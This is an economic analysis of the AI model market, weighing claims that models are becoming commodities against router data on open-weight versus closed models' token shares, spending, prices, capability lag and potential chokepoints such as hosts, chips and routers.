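Grogan argues that concern about the cost of training is out of date because leading models are becoming interchangeable. Most training data comes from the public internet, and published papers explain the main methods. DeepSeek, for example, reduced computation by designing a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If many developers can make a good model, its price should fall toward the cost of running it. Profit would then move from model developers to companies that combine models with private data and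 other software, much as Christensen said it moved away from the companies that assembled personal computers.

Grogan's main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan concludes that DeepSeek trained one for about a thousandth of that price.

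This comparison exaggerates the difference. Amodei's prediction was for future models, and he estimated that existing ones cost about $100 million, roughly 17 times DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's figure of $5 million to $6 million also probably covers only the final training run, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Breaking the Moat*, and DeepSeek built on years of expensive research by other companies.

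Even if DeepSeek's published methods greatly reduce costs, the leading labs can use them too and, as Sutton's theory predicts, spend the savings on better models. Any developer could then match last year's quality for less money, but a small one would still need a bigger budget to keep up with the leading labs' next models.

Grogan also argues that cloud companies inflated the labs' valuations by investing money that the labs then spent on the same companies' computing. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, a month before Grogan's paper, and in November it held what The Rundown AI called the biggest stock market debut ever. Buyers of those shares evidently don't expect its models to become a commodity soon.

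Interconnects gives a reason to think they may be right about the most demanding work. A closed lab can design the model, its tools and the product around it to fit together, whereas an open model has to work with many companies' software. Labs are also moving into fields such as law and health care, where much of the useful training material isn't on the public web. Christensen's theory predicts that an integrated company like this will keep its profits as long as customers need better performance than standard parts provide. A business that wants to sort customer emails may already have the quality it needs, but one that wants an agent to run a week-long research project probably doesn't.

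## Who gains from open-weight models: use, spending and capability

Businesses already run a growing volume of work on cheap open-weight models but spend most of their AI budgets on closed ones. The clearest evidence comes from model routers, which record how many tokens each model processes and what customers pay.

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the company's router between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of customers' spending.

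Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a rival router called AI Gateway. The June figures below come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Router and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of a closed token compared with an open one |
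|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 times |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | about 26% | about 10 times |

By October the open models' share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

The last column is each group's share of spending divided by its share of tokens, which gives its price relative to the average. On OpenRouter, that is 26/78, or 0.33, for open models and 74/22, or 3.4, for closed ones, so a closed token cost about ten times as much as an open one. If the spending share instead describes the week of November 9, when open models had 73% of tokens, a closed token cost about eight times as much. OpenRouter also gives away some tokens, and if most of those come from open models, customers pay more for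 the open tokens they do pay for than this calculation gives.

The closed labs' sales on OpenRouter grew even as their share of tokens fell. Paid spending there grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had received every dollar in January, their revenue would still have grown about sixfold. In music, by contrast, the majors' sales fell while the independents' share was rising. OpenRouter reports that since early October, spending has grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

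### Cheap models and premium models

Much of the price gap between closed and open models reflects the difference between premium and cheap models, whether or not their weights are public. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that on Vercel's gateway in early September, OpenAI's two premium models accounted for 27% of its tokens but 71% of its revenue. By the same calculation, a token on one of them cost on average 6.6 times as much as one on OpenAI's other models, almost as large a gap as the one between closed and open models in August.

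Open-weight models also vary widely in price. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending that month. DeepSeek's models processed a quarter of all tokens, but their share of spending barely changed. Customers will evidently pay more for an open model that can do more demanding work.

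Vercel attributes the pattern to buyers deciding how capable a model each task needs, then choosing by price among models at that level. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the money. This fits the forecast that open models will take routine work while a few leading models keep the hardest work. But price is only indirect evidence of how difficult a task is, since a company may also pay more when it trusts a supplier or hasn't tested a cheaper model.

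The gap in list prices is smaller. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalog, found that the median price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open ones, and that the gap had not measurably changed since 2023. The gap in what customers pay is probably larger because they send so much of their work to the cheapest open models.

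### Tokens, tasks and margins

Lower token prices don't always make tasks cheaper, because models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared 21,024 published prices from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted token prices were falling by about 52% a year. Yet the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than prices fell.

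Suppose open models use twice as many tokens per task as closed ones. A tenfold difference in token price would then mean only a fivefold difference in the cost of a task. Open models, with 78% of the tokens, would do about 64% of the tasks.

Agents complicate the comparison further. At each step, an agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model, so 99% of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter in October were input. Providers cache recently processed text, which makes it cheaper to reread. On average, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token.

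These differences affect the average price per token even when two models have the same price list. Suppose one model does agent work, with 90% cached input, 9% new input and 1% output, while the other answers single questions, with 80% new input and 20% output. The second model's tokens will cost about six times as much on average. So if cached input from agent work makes up more of open models' tokens, part of the tenfold gap comes from the type of token rather than the model. Closed models do plenty of agent work too, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

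These figures also aren't enough to calculate profit, which depends on the cost of processing tokens. Suppose a company hosting an open model charges 10 cents for a batch of tokens that costs 9 cents to process, while a lab charges $1 for a batch that costs 40 cents. The host has 1 cent left and the lab has 60 cents, but the lab still has to pay for research and training. If processing cost the lab 95 cents instead, the shares of spending would be the same, but the lab would have only 5 cents left.

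### Anthropic's lead

Anthropic received 64% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August and at least 61% in every month since December. Its August share alone gives an HHI above 4,000, more than twice the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. Open models received 14% of all spending that month, but 39% of spending on companies other than Anthropic. The high share for closed models therefore depends heavily on Anthropic.

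A chokepoint poorly explains Anthropic's lead, since Vercel says customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Vercel has a commercial reason to stress this, and a company that switches still has to test whether the new model performs as well on its tasks. But customers do switch often. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use to different models.

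When customers looked for savings in August, many stayed with Anthropic. According to Kitson, nine in ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 was about half the price. This looks more like competition on quality, as in Sutton's theory, than control over distribution.

Open models may still limit what labs can charge. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. The evidence from Vercel's gateway is mixed. The price of leading closed models rose about 12% per token in June, and in July Anthropic's tokens went from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average price of everyone else's. The average price across the gateway fell 13.6% that month because customers chose cheaper models, not because the labs cut their prices. With June's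 mix of models, it would have stayed about the same.

Price pressure may have increased since then. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that token prices fell sharply in the months before October, although no single index covers the whole market.

### What routers leave out

Companies usually sign up for a router to use several models and switch among them, so they are more likely than other customers to try a cheap new model. Router data leave out people who use the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps and businesses that buy directly from a lab. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, and this omission makes open models look less popular than they are.

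Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because they thought it covered too limited a range of users and models and favored models that customers couldn't easily get elsewhere.

Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures don't reflect discounts or the lower prices of cheaper hosts. It counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers, which leaves out Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

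A minority of heavy users can also account for much of the volume. In June, when open models had 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used any open model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

Routers carry only a small part of the total. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5% and was earning $140 million a year as of July 2026, which implies about $2.8 billion a year in customer spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts businesses' spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than 60 times as much. The comparison is rough, because OpenRouter has grown quickly since July and Menlo's total may include much besides access to models.

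If 5% of all spending on models went through routers, and open models received 26% of that money but only 5% of the rest, open models would have about 6% of the whole market.

### Businesses and consumers

Surveys and payment records outside the routers also show closed labs well ahead. Menlo's previous annual report, from December 2025, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It estimated open models' share at 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, and these estimates predate the rapid growth of open models in 2026.

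More recent figures come from Ramp, which sells expense-management software and can see what its customers buy. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid in July for a service that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. These percentages measure the share of customers, not spending, and don't capture open models that companies run on their own machines.

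The most popular consumer apps also run on closed models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a weekly count misses most people who open an app only once a month. Many of these users pay nothing, so the figures measure attention better than revenue. Even so, an open-weight developer can give a model away and still have far less direct access to consumers than OpenAI and Google do.

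### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It can then estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by measuring how long an open model takes to match a closed model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch's average gap as 8 points, or about four months.

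The gap typically widens when a lab releases a new model and narrows as open developers catch up, so an average is more useful than any one day's figure. On September 1, 2026, for example, the gap was only 5 points, or about two and a half months if 8 points take four months. That date favored open models, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that day and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Vercel's customers two days later.

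Mozilla, which promotes open AI, estimated from METR's tests that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

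Open models' time horizon was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is fragile because Mozilla used a simplified version of METR's method and a small change in either rate would move the date considerably. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, finds a somewhat longer lag, putting GLM 5.2 about level with where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had been six months earlier.

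The size of the gap depends on the task. Mozilla's report compares Kimi K3 with leading closed models, mostly using tests the developers ran.

| Type of work | Result |
|---|---|
| Building website interfaces | Kimi K3 ranked first when released |
| Completing tasks in a computer terminal | Kimi K3 88.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 |
| Fixing real software problems | Kimi K3 81.2, Claude Fable 5 86.6 |
| Professional knowledge work | Claude Fable 5 ahead by 92 Elo points |

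In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 92-point lead means winning about 63% of comparisons. Closed models also did much better at finding several facts in a very long text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on one such test, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

A four-month lead matters because AI models have short commercial lives. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models added in the previous six months. A lab with that lead can therefore sell a new level of ability without an open rival for much of the time when customers most want the model.

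The best open models cost less than their closed rivals, but the difference is less than tenfold. Kimi K3 scored two points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark, at 30% of Fable 5's list price. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, so even the cheapest models may become more expensive.

Developers also report other obstacles more often than capability. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. About 27% of respondents named the cost of computing as a problem, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. Closed labs package security certifications and support with their models,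 which gives them some of Teece's complementary assets.

### Who makes the open models

Longpre and colleagues measured concentration among open models using 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face.

Raw download counts are misleading because software often downloads the same older model repeatedly without using it. The researchers counted no more than one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For their main comparisons, they also counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

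Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Then Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that hobbyists could adapt to particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Companies' share fell from about 70% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. This is strong evidence that a free model can spread production, much as the optimists expect.

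Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Among models released in the year to August, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone had about 14%. Even so, the download shares of the ten leading developers imply an HHI of about 460 to 570, similar to that of a market with roughly 20 equal firms.

The largest of those ten, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of downloads. Like similar groups, it converts other developers' models into forms that run more easily on ordinary computers, and it doesn't train leading models itself. When a person downloads a converted version of Qwen, the download counts toward the group that converted it, not Alibaba. Attributing downloads to the original developers could therefore give Chinese companies a larger share.

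Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A host might download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while a hobbyist might download it and never open it. The data also include many small models for tasks such as sorting images. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of DeepSeek's leading models.

Use of open models on routers is much more concentrated. In July 2026, DeepSeek processed about 70% of the open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway. On OpenRouter in August, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open-weight, and seven of those came from China, according to Mozilla. But DeepSeek's lead on Vercel is new and may not last, since it had less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, from May, found that customers had no loyalty to particular open-model developers.

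The supply of open-weight models has also become a little less dependent on China. Meta kept the original Muse Spark closed but published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open in October. Patience reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and that Meta considers it the most capable American open-weight model.

### Possible chokepoints

Few companies want to run a very large model themselves, so the most obvious way for them to use an open one is through a hosting company. So far the hosting market looks competitive. The number of companies hosting models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and several often sell access to the same model, so a host that raises its price can lose customers to another with identical weights. However, the count doesn't show each host's share of the business, and a few large ones could have most of it.

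Every host needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI. This gives Nvidia power over hosting costs, including those of closed labs, except where they use chips from other companies, such as Google. A small user can avoid data centers by accepting a weaker model. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, while one that needs a full server scores 10 points below.

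Hugging Face has a stronger position as a place to find and download models. It hosts more than 2 million, and developers who left the site would be harder to find. But anyone can copy the weights to another site, and Hugging Face doesn't take a share of what companies earn from the models, so its position is like that of Apple's podcast directory.

Routers are more like stores, since customers pay through them and they can influence which model gets a request. The payments company Stripe agreed on August 19, 2026, to buy OpenRouter, according to Mozilla. Sacra cites a reported price of about $10 billion, about 71 times the router's estimated annual revenue.

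OpenRouter's 5% fee is far below the 30% that Steam charges most developers. Because the fee is a percentage of spending, OpenRouter's income falls from $5 to 50 cents when a customer moves $100 of work from a closed model to an open one that costs a tenth as much. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen about 60% as customers have chosen cheaper models. A router could respond by steering customers toward expensive models, but in this example it would earn more from the open model if switching led the customer to use more than ten times as many tokens.

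At a 5% fee, OpenRouter would need to handle $20 billion of spending a year to earn $1 billion. A buyer paying $10 billion must therefore expect much more traffic, a higher fee or income from related services. Stripe might keep customers by combining access to models with the payment services they already use. But Vercel, Databricks and several other companies now offer routing too, so customers could switch if the fee rose.
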